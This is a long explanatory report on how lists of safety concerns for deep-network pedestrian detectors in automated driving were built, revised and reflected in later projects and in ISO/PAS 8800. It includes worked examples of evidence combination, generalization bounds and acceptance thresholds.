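belief = (0.70 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.85

The top goal requires robustness to noise and to blur, so here the beliefs are multiplied, and so are the plausibilities:

belief = 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.51

plausibility = 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

Support for the top goal lies between 0.51 and 0.81. Most of the undecided mass comes from the blur test, so the team should improve that test first.

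The calculation is easy to misuse. Applying Dempster's rule to noise and blur as well would give a belief of 0.93, because the good result for noise would make up for the weaker one for blur. The rule also assumes independent evidence, so counting dataset A twice would raise its belief from 0.70 to about 0.90 without any new information. Combining two test sets made by disturbing the same clean images is close to this mistake.

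Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, found that an informal argument for one safeguard was logically incomplete. The safeguard makes every predicted box 1.9 times wider and 1.2 times taller so that it covers the whole pedestrian. The argument assumes that the training data faithfully represent the operational design domain (ODD) and that the enlarged boxes cover all the labelled boxes in the training data. When they translated the argument into logic and checked it with a theorem prover, the conclusion did not follow. The argument also needed the premise that the labels really enclose the pedestrians, and the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

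An engineer who was certain of both original premises could combine them and report complete confidence in a conclusion that does not follow from them. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat the combined value as an upper limit. In the example above, adding a premise about correct labels with a belief of 0.90 would lower the top belief from 0.51 to 0.46. This missing premise concerns labelling quality, which is one of the twelve safety concerns, so the list could also be used as a set of questions for finding premises missing from an argument.

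### What existed in June 2022

By the end of the project, Valeo had applied the Dempster–Shafer method to the brittleness workstream's own results. The trial covered two networks, two kinds of disturbance and three strengths of each, or twelve combinations. The partners had also joined their partial arguments into an overall GSN argument, using safety contracts as the connections. Its parts were at different stages:

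| Part | What the partners had finished | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Overall argument | A structure from the hazards down to the detector, with places to attach the workstreams' results | Justified pass marks for many of the claims |
| Brittleness | Two graphs, with experiments on three disturbances | Other disturbances, such as fog and snow |
| Data | Four patterns, for dataset properties in general, accurateness, fidelity and representativity | Worked instances beyond fidelity and representativity |
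| Combining evidence | A trial on experimental results | An agreed way to turn test results into masses |
| Meta LRP, a heatmap-based method | A draft argument | Experimental evidence, so the team left it out of the overall argument |
| Pilot case on pixels outside the box | An argument and a final report | A link to the detector itself, since the case concerned only a monitor |

Two further reasons for leaving out the pilot case were that it was very simplified and that it followed a strategy the partners had since abandoned. Leaving out unsupported or unsuitable drafts made the overall argument more credible but less complete.

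Fraunhofer IAIS describes the project's core achievement as an industry consensus on how to build an evidence-based safety argument. The final structure supports that description for the project's partners, though it is easier to agree on how to build the argument than on what result a detector must achieve.

### When is a concern sufficiently mitigated?

Willers and colleagues had left this question open in 2020. Missing thresholds are a problem throughout the project's argument, which sets none for fog density, the number of wheelchair users, the acceptable loss under noise or the mass an expert assigns to a test result.

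The partners' answer was to derive the threshold from what the whole car has to achieve. ISO 21448 requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each hazard, and engineers can divide it among the components. Suppose a car may overlook at most 1 in 100,000 relevant pedestrians, and its lidar finds 99.9 per cent of the people the camera misses. The camera may then miss 1 in 100:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

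This makes the camera's target testable. Detecting about 300 independent pedestrians without a miss would support that target at 95 per cent confidence, while testing the whole system directly would take about 300,000.

The saving is smaller than it looks, though, because the figure for the lidar needs evidence too. To show that the lidar overlooks at most 1 in 1,000 of the people the camera misses, engineers need about 3,000 camera misses in which the lidar found everyone. If the camera misses 1 in 100 pedestrians, they would have to test 300,000 pedestrians to collect that many misses. They can shorten the work by looking for situations that are hard for the camera, but then they have to argue that the misses in those situations resemble the ones in ordinary traffic. If the lidar finds only 98 per cent of the people the camera misses, perhaps because heavy rain affects both sensors, the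 camera must miss no more than 1 in 2,000 pedestrians.

The partners also wanted to combine direct estimates of the failure rate with measurements of particular weaknesses, evidence that measures taken during development had worked, and evidence that safeguards work while the car is driving. They did not expect any one kind of evidence to be enough. This is a reasonable response to the limits of testing. If a detector is stable under noise, a correct result on one image is better evidence about similar images. Of two detectors with the same measured miss rate, the more stable one deserves more trust, but nobody can yet calculate how much more. The partners listed combining quantitative and qualitative evidence as a topic for future research.

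The workstreams do not solve the problem either. A team stops trying new measures once one is effective enough, so it needs a threshold for effectiveness. As an example of an acceptance criterion, the partners gave a rate of 95 per cent for correct detections with high confidence, with the remaining errors spread evenly over all scenarios. The even spread is valuable because it rules out a detector that makes most of its errors at night, for example. But the 95 per cent is an illustration, and a real project would have to derive its own figure from the abilities of the network and the other sensors.

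Another established stopping rule in safety engineering is to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". A team following this rule would keep improving the detector as long as the gain in safety justified the cost. The rule helps with concerns that have no natural pass mark, such as incomprehensible behaviour. However, the detector may still be too dangerous to use after the team has done everything practicable, so the team also needs an upper limit on the risk.

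The partners concluded that a convincing assurance case is possible if the system's design allows for the network's weaknesses and engineers can determine the remaining failures with enough confidence. They did not settle how much remaining risk society and the law should accept. Engineers can calculate an acceptable miss rate for the camera from that level of risk and reliable data on the other sensors. They have no comparable calculation for calibration error or the share of wrong labels, so two competent teams could set different limits for the same car.

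## How was the list revised after the project?

Abrecht and colleagues posted a revised version of the nine-item Bosch list in 2023, after KI Absicherung had ended, and published it in a journal in 2024. The new list has fourteen concerns in four categories and no table of mitigation methods. Another researcher connected the original nine concerns to the mathematics of generalization, and a German rail project turned them into requirements that an assessor can check.

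### From nine concerns to fourteen

Abrecht and colleagues started from the nine Bosch headings rather than the project's merged list of twelve. They attribute the changes to discussions with safety experts and feedback from engineers. Like the 2020 paper, theirs does not name the people consulted or explain how the group settled disagreements.

| Revised concern | Concern in the 2020 list | Change |
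|---|---|---|
| **Open-world context** | | |
| Highly limited specifiability of the operational design domain (ODD) | Data distribution is not a good approximation of real world (SC-1) | Split |
| Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | SC-1 | Split |
| Distributional shift over time | Distributional shift over time (SC-2) | Kept |
| **Data and dataset preparation** | | |
| Leakage in the development cycle | Inadequate separation of test and training data (SC-7) | Kept |
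| Insufficient labeling quality | Dependence on labeling quality (SC-8) | Kept |
| Susceptibility to (data) biases | SC-1 | Split |
| Domain mismatch | SC-1 | Split |
| **DNN characteristics** | | |
| Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | — | New |
| Uncertainty quantification challenges | Unreliable confidence information (SC-5) | Extended |
| Brittleness | Brittleness of DNNs (SC-6) | Kept |
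| Incomprehensibility | Incomprehensible behavior (SC-3) | Kept |
| **Analysis and evaluation** | | |
| Misalignment of intention, specification, and implementation | — | New |
| Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics (SC-9) | Extended |
| Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Unknown behavior in rare critical situations (SC-4) | Kept |

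The categories should help a company decide who is responsible for each concern. Change over time, such as a city introducing rental scooters, moved from the data category to the open-world category because a data engineer cannot prevent it, though they can fix a leak between training and test images. Abrecht and colleagues add that concerns in the first and last categories would affect any component of an automated car, while those in the middle two are specific to deep learning.

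The revised list keeps brittleness but broadens it to include detections that flicker from one video frame to the next. The extended entry on uncertainty separates noise in the data from gaps in what the network has learned. It also includes a warning that softmax values assume a closed world. They always add up to 100 per cent across the known classes, so a network with no class for delivery robots has to count one as something else. The entry on evaluation now includes processing time, which the project had listed separately as "lack of algorithmic efficiency". The revision has no heading for "insufficient plausibility", the other entry that the project had taken from Valeo and Volkswagen.

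Abrecht and colleagues also narrowed the definition. A concern is now the source of a functional insufficiency in the DNN, whereas in 2020 it could also be something that makes safety hard to assess. The new wording matches the cause-and-effect chain in ISO 21448 but fits their list less well. Leaked test images, for example, keep engineers from noticing the people a detector misses, but they don't cause the misses. Incomprehensibility is on the list because it limits the safety argument, a reason the 2020 definition would have covered.

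### One heading becomes four

The old heading about data that approximate the world badly covered several faults. Suppose a detector misses a woman riding an electric scooter on a wet street at night. Each of the four new concerns points to a different explanation:

| Revised concern | What went wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Limited specifiability | Nobody had thought of scooter riders or wet-road reflections when writing the ODD | Extend the ODD, and record widely enough to catch details that nobody listed |
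| Insufficient coverage | The ODD includes scooter riders at night, but the dataset has almost none | Collect more, and watch for further gaps in the field |
| Data biases | Scooter riders are as rare in the data as on the street, so the network learned them badly | Add examples on purpose, then check whether detection of other people has suffered |
| Domain mismatch | The dataset has plenty of scooter riders, but they come from a simulator or a different camera | Use the car's own camera, or show that the difference does no harm |

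The first row changes the meaning of the project's entry "Inadequate ODD spec.", which suggests that a more careful team could write an adequate specification. Abrecht and colleagues hold that nobody can, because the possible combinations at the pixel level are practically infinite. The ODD can help engineers decide where and when to record, but the recordings have to capture the unlisted details by chance. For this purpose they prefer varied real-world recordings to test tracks and to synthetic data, such as the images KI Absicherung relied on.

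Separating coverage from bias is the most useful part of the split because the two can conflict. For example, adding wheelchair users to the dataset so that the network detects them better makes the dataset less like the street. Under the 2020 heading, the dataset without the additions would have counted as the better approximation of the real world. Abrecht and colleagues judge bias by the properties the developers want the network to have, including not systematically failing one group of people. They recommend evaluating such groups separately.

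The distinction between coverage and domain mismatch is less clear. If a team records data in Munich and the car drives in Lisbon, the data lack Lisbon's local vehicles and street signs. That is a gap in coverage, but Abrecht and colleagues also count the absence of objects from another region as domain mismatch.

### Model building and misalignment

The first new concern, "idiosyncrasies of the model building process", covers decisions developers make to get a network to perform well: which training images to emphasise, how to define the loss, and which architecture to use. The standard classification loss, −log p, depends only on the probability p of the correct class. If p is 0.1, the loss is 2.3, whether the network has classified a bus as a truck or a person as road. Developers can give the second mistake more weight, but the network may then start detecting people on empty roads. Abrecht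 and colleagues ask developers to justify such decisions with evidence about possible side effects, because later tests may miss some.

This entry fills the gap on training in the earlier lists, but it is much vaguer than one like leakage. Almost any decision in a project could count as an idiosyncrasy, so a team will find it hard to know when to stop looking.

The second addition concerns differences between what engineers intend, what they specify and what the trained network does. Engineers might intend the detector to find everyone the car could hurt. Their specification consists largely of annotated images, and the annotators may have skipped people who are mostly hidden. The network may have learned something different again, such as finding upright figures. Because training produces this behaviour indirectly, engineers have no program text to compare with the specification.

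Two networks can therefore perform equally well by their loss functions and still have completely different weaknesses. Valeo's four identically trained networks, for example, scored almost the same but made different mistakes.

Abrecht and colleagues concede that systems engineering could handle intentions and requirements, but they include misalignment so that systems, safety and machine-learning engineers have to talk to each other. That is a sensible aim, but the entry doesn't fit well in a list of underlying causes. A detector that misses pedestrians is by definition not doing what its developers intended, so misalignment is as much a result of most of the other concerns as a cause of them.

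### Why the mitigation table disappeared

The 2020 paper linked its nine concerns to ten mitigation approaches. Abrecht and colleagues described only the concerns. They argue that concerns follow from the application and the network's task, so a company can reuse its work on them across projects. Mitigations and their evaluation usually depend on a specific system and need adapting before use elsewhere. A concern can also have several mitigations, and vice versa. Adversarial training and sensor fusion can both help against adversarial examples, and sensor fusion also helps with unstable predictions and with estimating uncertainty.

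The argument is convincing for measured effects, such as AugMix's gains in image classification, but the reason for using a method often does transfer. Keeping each city's images in either the training or the test set reduces leakage in any driving project, and Abrecht and colleagues cite the Cityscapes dataset as an example. They also mention withheld test sets, drift detection and monitoring for unfamiliar images. The advice is still in the paper, but it is scattered through the text, so a developer with a specific problem will take longer to find it.

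Because the revised list leaves out methods, it will go out of date more slowly, and it doesn't tempt a team to tick off a concern just because it has applied the method listed beside it. The omission matters most for the two added concerns, model building and misalignment, because the 2020 table has no rows for them. A developer worried about brittleness can still look up methods in that table.

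The concerns transfer only to a limited range of systems. Abrecht and colleagues assume a fixed system and a perception network that learns from labelled or similar data, with no feedback loop. They note that end-to-end driving, which involves learning the driving task as well as perception, raises further challenges.

### Are overlapping concerns a problem?

Abrecht and colleagues accept that some of the fourteen concerns overlap, but say this does no harm because a mitigation that works in the overlap addresses every concern there. Their example is distributional shift, which appears both as change over time and as domain mismatch. Drift detection, which checks whether incoming images still resemble the development data, may help with both. But a company can reduce domain mismatch through its choice of camera, while changes over time, such as new fashions, are outside its control. If both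 came under a single broad heading, engineers might fix the camera and assume they had dealt with both.

This is a good defence of the list as a reminder, but overlap causes more trouble when engineers add up evidence. If one drift detector supports the claims about both kinds of shift, they must not count it as two independent pieces of evidence. Teams also need to agree who is responsible for concerns that overlap. In the Lisbon example, the engineers responsible for the ODD and those responsible for the dataset could each assume that the other group is handling the missing vehicles.

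### A link to generalization bounds

Condurache had already reworked the original nine concerns in 2022, in *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning*. Condurache, who also works at Bosch, argues that machine-learning failures are mainly failures to generalize, so the theory of generalization should show which factors engineers need to control.

The simplest result in that theory starts with a classifier whose true error rate is above ε. The probability that it nevertheless gets m independent training examples all right is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). If training can choose among C possible classifiers, the probability that at least one bad one looks perfect is at most C · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small accepted probability δ and solving for ε gives:

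ε = (1/m) · (ln C + ln(1/δ))

With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier that makes no mistakes on the training examples has a true error rate no higher than this limit. For 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. A more general version allows for training mistakes and infinitely many candidates.

Condurache reads off the factors that control generalization: the error on the training set, the complexity of the set of candidates, the number of examples, and whether these are a suitable, independent sample. Each concern then has a cause and at least one factor, with one exception:

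| Cause | Concern | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Poor development environment | Label quality | Training error |
| | Separation of training and test data | Independence of the sample |
| Bad data | Inappropriate sample; missing rare cases | Number and suitability of examples |
| | Distribution shift | Suitability of examples |
| Poor design | Brittleness; unreliable confidence | Complexity; suitability of examples |
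| | Wrong metrics | Complexity; training error |
| Reliance on correlations | Incomprehensible behaviour | None |

This gives the list a reason for grouping these concerns, which it had lacked, but it does not give engineers a usable number. A network with 10 million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^320,000,000 possible settings, so ln C is about 222 million. With a million training images, the formula limits the error rate to 222, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Condurache mentions refined complexity measures that also depend on the data and the training procedure, but uses the bounds to identify factors and does not calculate a bound for a real detector.

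The formula also weights every error equally. Condurache writes that safety means performance for the concerns engineers can address, but this holds only if the performance measure already weights errors by how dangerous they are.

Condurache ranks data above design and recommends "continuous sampling" by a fleet of cars, which resembles the continuous updating in the 2020 table. While people still drive, the system can compare its decisions with the driver's and collect the cases where they differ. Abrecht and colleagues object that DNN safety problems also come from the open world and from evaluation, not only from design and training. The objection is too broad, because Condurache's table lists a changing world under bad data. The objection is fairer on evaluation, where Condurache treats wrong metrics as a design fault.

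### Verifiable requirements for a driverless train

Abrecht and colleagues moved away from mitigations, but researchers from Siemens, the Technical University of Munich and Fraunhofer IKS tied concerns and evidence more closely together. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, build on the 2020 Bosch list and a later extension of it, and do not cite the fourteen-item revision. Their "Landscape" is a method for producing the part of an assurance case that deals with AI-specific problems:

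1. A team of AI, safety and railway experts selects the concerns that apply. "Problems with synthetic data", for example, matters only if the project uses such data.
2. The team breaks each concern down into goals for the particular system.
3. It turns each goal into verifiable requirements, which the evidence either meets or fails.
4. Engineers apply metrics and mitigation measures at the relevant stage of development or operation, and repeat this until they meet every requirement.

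The results go into a table with one row for each combination of concern, life-cycle stage, goal, requirement and measure. An engineer can filter the table to see everything due during data collection, or to find a concern that no metric covers.

Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network that marks the railway track in a camera image. For inaccurate labels, one goal is a sound labelling process. Annotators might otherwise disagree about whether "track" means the metal rails or the whole structure, so one requirement is that they pass a test on the guidelines. Another goal is to measure how much label errors matter. Engineers train the same type of network once with accurate labels and once with deliberately damaged ones, then test both on accurate labels:

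|score with accurate labels − score with damaged labels| ≤ ε

Here ε is a limit the team sets beforehand. If ε is 3 points, scores of 88 and 86 per cent meet the requirement. The result covers only the kind of damage the engineers introduced, and random errors tend to do less harm than systematic ones. Valeo's identical training runs differed by about a point, so chance could decide the outcome if ε is as small as 1 point. Schnitzer and colleagues ask for the same starting weights and setup in both runs, which removes some of this variation, but repeating the comparison with several sets of starting weights would be more reliable.

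For synthetic data, they require similar average scores on real and synthetic images. A network that is equally bad on both would pass this test, and so would one that fails on different scenes in each, so they also compare the network's internal activity on the two kinds of image. For robustness, they require a minimum score for every condition in the ODD, such as dust on the lens. Good results in bright light therefore cannot offset poor results in rain.

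Some concerns are hard to quantify. One is "poor model design choices", which resembles the Bosch engineers' new entry on model building. The example requirement for it is that at least n independent experts approve the reasons for the design. This defines when a vague concern counts as addressed, although the experts may all overlook the same flaw.

Schnitzer and colleagues describe their aim as demonstrating the "absence" of safety concerns, which is too strong because a brittle network that passes its tests is still somewhat brittle. They are more careful about the result, saying that the method does not estimate the probability of harm and that breaking a concern down into goals may lose part of it. They leave the thresholds to each project's experts.

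### How safe.trAIn used the method

The track detector came from safe.trAIn, a publicly funded project on driverless regional trains that ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Fraunhofer's final report, *Nachweis der Vertrauenswürdigkeit von KI-Methoden für den autonomen Schienenverkehr* by Weiß, Drabek and colleagues, lists KI Absicherung among the earlier projects whose work the partners could draw on. Mock, who had described KI Absicherung's assurance case, co-wrote the report.

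*Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, describes how the Landscape grew to 22 concerns. These concerns determined the safety case for each AI component, which the partners drew in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). They also implemented 20 metrics and wrote a fact sheet for each, recording its limits and the related concerns. Weiß and colleagues report that a separate analysis early in the project had found very few metrics for explainability.

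Safe.trAIn also had a clear target for the whole perception system. Regional trains meet a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so the partners allowed at most a 1 per cent probability of failing when one appears, which means a recall of at least 99 per cent. As in KI Absicherung, the thresholds for individual concerns still depended on expert judgement.

The testing organisations TÜV Nord, TÜV Süd and TÜV Rheinland, which were partners in the project, assessed the concept. According to Meller and colleagues, the three organisations found it plausible and traceable, with reservations because the system was only a prototype. This is better support than KI Absicherung's list had on its own, because professional assessors examined how the concerns would work in a safety case. But the assessors belonged to the same consortium and assessed only a method, and no train received approval on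 the basis of their assessment.

### Old and new lists in 2026

The fourteen-item version has not replaced the earlier versions. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) write that there is no common taxonomy of DNN limitations. They cite the 2020 Bosch list but not its revision, and choose the five insufficiencies from Valeo and Volkswagen because these translate directly into safety and security risks.

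They analyzed each of the five using two established procedures, one for accidental hazards and one for deliberate attacks. In the security analysis, they rate threats that exploit poor generalization or poor robustness as high risks, those that exploit poor explainability or plausibility as medium, and those that exploit inefficiency as medium or low. The ratings are the three researchers' own judgement, as they acknowledge, and are not based on incident data.

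For the train, Schnitzer and colleagues set adversarial attacks aside because they were extremely unlikely according to the project's risk analysis. Pavlitska and colleagues, however, assign a high risk to a sticker that makes a car's network see an empty road. Because the same concern can matter far more in one system than in another, a team that reuses the list still has to repeat the assessment.

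The shorter list is also a poor fit for one of their threats, in which an attacker slips manipulated images into the training data. Pavlitska and colleagues file this under lack of robustness because none of the five headings concerns data. In the Bosch revision, an engineer would look for it under data and dataset preparation, and the people who do that work could prevent it.

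## Did the list influence KI Wissen and ISO/PAS 8800?

The list may have influenced both, but public documents prove neither case, and the evidence for KI Wissen is especially thin. The driverless-train project safe.trAIn shows what good evidence looks like: Schnitzer and colleagues name the 2020 Bosch list as a starting point for their method, so a reader can compare the two. For KI Wissen and ISO/PAS 8800, a reader has to piece the answer together from three kinds of evidence:

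- **Citation.** A later document names the list or one of the papers behind it. Its writers therefore knew the source, though they may have made little use of it.
- **Shared people or partners.** Someone who worked with the list also worked on the later document. The ideas could have travelled this way, but they need not have.
- **Similar content.** Both documents describe the same problem. This is the weakest evidence, because machine-learning researchers had written about brittleness and overconfidence long before KI Absicherung.

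### What KI Wissen set out to do

KI Wissen (German for "AI knowledge") tried to combine what a network learns from data with what people already know, such as traffic rules and physics. Continental, which led the project, describes it in *‘KI Wissen’ Ends With Final Event in Frankfurt* (2024) as the fourth and last project of the original KI Familie. The research institute fortiss, which took part, reports in *Case study KI Wissen* that the project had 15 partners and was funded by the economics ministry, which also funded KI Absicherung.

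*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll et al., 2022), KI Wissen's survey, sorts methods into knowledge integration, extraction and conformity.

Integration puts knowledge into the network. A simple way is to add a term to the training loss:

loss = data loss + λ · rule violation

Suppose the rule is that no pedestrian is taller than 2.5 metres. A predicted height of 1.8 metres adds nothing to the loss, while one of 4 metres adds 1.5 · λ. This is a soft constraint, because the network can still break the rule if that reduces the data loss enough. Engineers can instead build the limit into the network so that it cannot output a larger value. This hard constraint causes errors when the rule is wrong, as it would be for a street performer on stilts.

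Physical knowledge can also take the form of a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each quantity depends on its causes. The engineering firm e:fs TechHub worked on such a model, according to its final report, *KI Wissen*. With a causal model of a braking car, engineers can change one quantity and calculate what would have happened, for example if the car had braked half a second earlier. Wörmann and colleagues see clear uses for this in planning a route or predicting other vehicles' movements. They find it harder to apply to perception, because it is difficult to get from pixels to objects with causal reasoning.

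Fraunhofer FOKUS's *KI Wissen* describes work on reconciling legal traffic rules with general knowledge and unwritten rules of conduct. Traffic rules need priorities as well as equations, because a car may have to cross a solid line to let an ambulance through. A fixed penalty for crossing the line would train it to behave wrongly in that situation.

Extraction goes in the other direction and draws rules or visual explanations out of a trained network. Conformity means checking whether a network respects what people know. The strictest check is formal verification, which tries to prove that no input in a given range can make the network break a rule. This is difficult because networks contain many units that output z = max(0, c) for an input c. If c can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, a verifier can replace the unit with three simpler limits:

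z ≥ 0, z ≥ c, and z ≤ u · (c − l) / (u − l)

For l = −1, u = 3 and c = 1, the true output is 1, but the limits allow anything from 1 to 1.5. A rule that holds for all the allowed values also holds for the real network, but a failure may be a false alarm caused only by the extra values. Wörmann and colleagues report that one early tool could handle at most 20 hidden units. Later tools can handle larger networks, but a property such as "the car always stops at a stop sign" is still very hard to verify.

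### Traces of the list in KI Wissen

The survey's bibliography has more than 1,000 entries. It includes the paper by Sämann and colleagues, whose five insufficiencies were one of the three sources of KI Absicherung's list, but not the 2020 Bosch paper, the four-item paper by Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues, or KI Absicherung's own survey of methods. The citation is therefore to a forerunner of the list, and one entry among more than 1,000 is little evidence of how much that paper's ideas mattered.

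The omission of the survey of methods is surprising, because Sebastian Houben and Gesina Schwalbe co-wrote both surveys and knew KI Absicherung's work first-hand. If the list had shaped KI Wissen's survey, one of them would probably have cited a paper that presents the list.

The evidence of influence is clearer for one technique than for the list. The bibliography includes a 2022 paper by Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid on verifying perception networks with fuzzy logic and concept embeddings, part of the same line of work as Schwalbe's check that every head belongs to a person. Schwalbe also co-wrote the survey's part on monitoring networks while the car is driving.

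The two projects also shared many partners. Of the twelve institutions behind KI Wissen's survey, at least seven were partners in KI Absicherung: Continental, Bosch, Valeo, the research centres FZI, DLR and DFKI, and Fraunhofer, through its institute IAIS. But neither of the survey's two Bosch authors was among the four engineers who wrote the Bosch list, and Sämann was not among the survey's three Valeo authors.

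Partner lists can also omit organizations that contributed to a project. The institute fortiss reports in *Knowledge as the key to the future of autonomous driving* that it contributed to KI Absicherung, but Fraunhofer IAIS does not include it among the 24 partners.

The projects overlap a good deal in content. Wörmann and colleagues start from situations that the training data represent badly and from networks that people cannot interpret. They want models that withstand disturbances and generalise better. fortiss' *KI Wissen* names plausibility as a further aim of the project. An engineer could reasonably treat much of KI Wissen as a search for ways to mitigate "insufficient plausibility".

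But both projects could have taken these worries from the same research. The survey's section on pedestrian detection relies on a 2021 study by Hasan and colleagues, who trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on others. Specialised pedestrian detectors did worse than general object detectors trained on larger and more varied data. A reader of that study would have reason to worry about unrepresentative data without having seen KI Absicherung's list.

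The documented connections are shared partners, two shared authors, the same funder and one citation of a forerunner. Similarly, the later project Safe AI Engineering's work on pedestrian recognition shows that the subject continued, but not that the engineers used the list.

### How ISO/PAS 8800 came about

ISO/PAS 8800 is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a type of document ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. DIN, the German standards institute, names the responsible international group in *Road vehicles* as working group 14, "Safety and Artificial Intelligence".

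| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | The Bosch engineers complete their list of nine concerns |
| 10 September 2021 | DIN's project entry for the specification begins |
| June 2022 | KI Absicherung ends |
| 2023 | Abrecht and colleagues post the revised list of fourteen concerns |
| 6 August 2024 | Date of a late draft of the specification |
| December 2024 | ISO publishes the specification |
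| 10 February 2026 | ISO records a decision to revise it |

The original list existed well before this work began, so it could have influenced the drafters from the start. The Bosch engineers wrote the fourteen-item revision while the specification was also in progress, so either document could have influenced the other.

The form of the next edition is not yet clear. ISO's record of the specification lists two preliminary projects for a revised version, 8800-1 and 8800-2, both marked as abandoned.

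### What the specification covers

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers risks from AI outside the vehicle, such as a roadside system that detects objects for the vehicle, but not the development of such systems. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to that unit, but ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, does not, because the unit does not rely on information about surrounding traffic.

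KI Absicherung's list is much narrower and more detailed than ISO/PAS 8800, because the partners wrote it for neural networks that perceive the road. ISO says the specification deals mainly with machine learning and does not focus on the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks. So even a drafter who had read the list closely would have had reason to leave most of it out.

The specification's 172 pages mainly describe a process:

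1. Engineers analyse the vehicle's hazards under other standards and assign safety requirements to the AI system.
2. Developers derive more specific AI safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what ISO recommends they use for this, including a definition of the possible inputs, the safety properties of the AI system and insufficiencies found during operation.
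3. They choose the type of AI, the architecture and the development measures, and prepare the data.
4. They test the system and analyse its remaining weaknesses.
5. They combine the results in an assurance argument.
6. They monitor the system in the field and re-evaluate the argument periodically.

ISO explains that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for one set of detailed requirements to suit every project. The specification therefore focuses on principles that each project can use to build its own argument.

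*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects to the process's assumption that, by the time the specification applies, someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, this is not true of level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions but a person must take over on request. KI Absicherung's partners struggled with the same step when they tried to derive a limit for the camera from a target for the whole car. They could not have taken the answer from the specification, which leaves that step to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

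### Comparing the specification with the list

ISO's August 2024 draft has a more detailed table of contents than the public preview of the final version, especially for Annex G on development measures. The comparison below uses both.

| Entry in the project's list | Closest heading in the specification or draft | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Representativity; labeling quality; train/test data separation | "Data-related considerations" | Clause 11 |
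| Inadequate ODD specification | "Refinement of the input space definition" | Clause 9 |
| Distributional shift over time | "Distributional shift and its mitigation" | Annex G, draft |
| Rare critical situations | "Out of distribution data and its mitigation" (partial match) | Annex G, draft |
| Unreliable confidence | "Confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification" | Annex G, draft |
| Brittleness | "Robust learning" | Annex G, draft |
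| Incomprehensible behaviour | "Attention or saliency maps"; "Interpretable latent features" | Annex G, draft |
| Insufficient plausibility | None | — |
| Safety-relevant metrics | "Evaluation of the safety-related performance" | Clause 12 |
| Lack of efficiency | "Considerations related to the target execution environment" | Annex G, draft |

Nearly every entry has a counterpart, which looks impressive at first. But the weight of a match depends on how likely it would have been anyway. Suppose the drafters had a 95 per cent chance of including a heading on distributional shift if they knew the list, and a 90 per cent chance if they did not. The match then multiplies the odds of influence by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Nine independent matches of this kind would multiply the odds by only about 1.6:

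(0.95 / 0.90)⁹ ≈ 1.6

An unusual heading would be much stronger evidence of influence than a common one. If, to use invented figures, it had a 30 per cent chance of appearing with the list's influence and a 3 per cent chance without it, a match would multiply the odds of influence by ten. Calibration, saliency maps and distributional shift are standard terms in machine learning, so matches on them are weaker evidence. The list's more distinctive entries would be better evidence, but several have no heading of their own. For example, there is no heading for labels or the separation of test data, though clause 11 may well cover both.

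One unusual match is between the draft's Annex G, which has a section called "Alignment of intention", and the revised Bosch list, which includes "misalignment of intention, specification, and implementation". A common source could also explain this. Abrecht and colleagues took the distinction between what engineers intend, specify and implement from a 2019 paper by Stellet and colleagues, which the drafters could have read too.

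Half of the list's twelve entries are data problems, and clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 spends about 16 pages on data. The list names particular faults, while the clause follows a dataset through its life, from requirements and design to verification, validation and maintenance. The clause's longest part, about six pages, covers analysing a dataset for safety problems, which the specification requires during development. An engineer could use the list there as a set of questions, for example whether annotators overlooked people at bus stops.

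The project's list and the specification have less in common on safety-related properties. Pavlitska and colleagues report that the specification's properties of an AI model include robustness, generalization capability, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness. These are qualities a system should have, whereas most of the project's entries are reasons why it might lack them. They found the properties too broad for perception in cars. Their overview table does not mark the specification as covering explainability, but their text says it addresses the topic, and the draft's headings on saliency maps and interpretable features support the text.

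Some of the similarities may come from another technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers functional safety and AI in general. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it contains six properties for automotive camera perception: specifiability, generalization, domain shift, robustness, diversity and confidence. Several resemble headings in the revised Bosch list. ISO states that ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the report's general framework on safety properties to road vehicles, so its drafters could have found these ideas in TR 5469.

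The specification most resembles KI Absicherung in its account of causes. It proposes a causal model of where functional insufficiencies come from, and derives safety requirements and measures against the risk from that model. KI Absicherung follows the same order, from concern to requirement to mitigation method. The two also use similar terms for wrong outputs. The specification has a section on restricting "output insufficiencies", and Abrecht and colleagues use the same expression for what happens when a triggering condition exposes a weakness.

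Here too, the list and the specification share a source, ISO 21448. Abrecht and colleagues say they aligned their terms with that standard. ISO says ISO/PAS 8800 brings together concepts from an annex of ISO 21448 and an annex of ISO/TS 5083, a document on automated driving systems. Two groups extending the same standard to neural networks are likely to arrive at similar chains of cause and effect.

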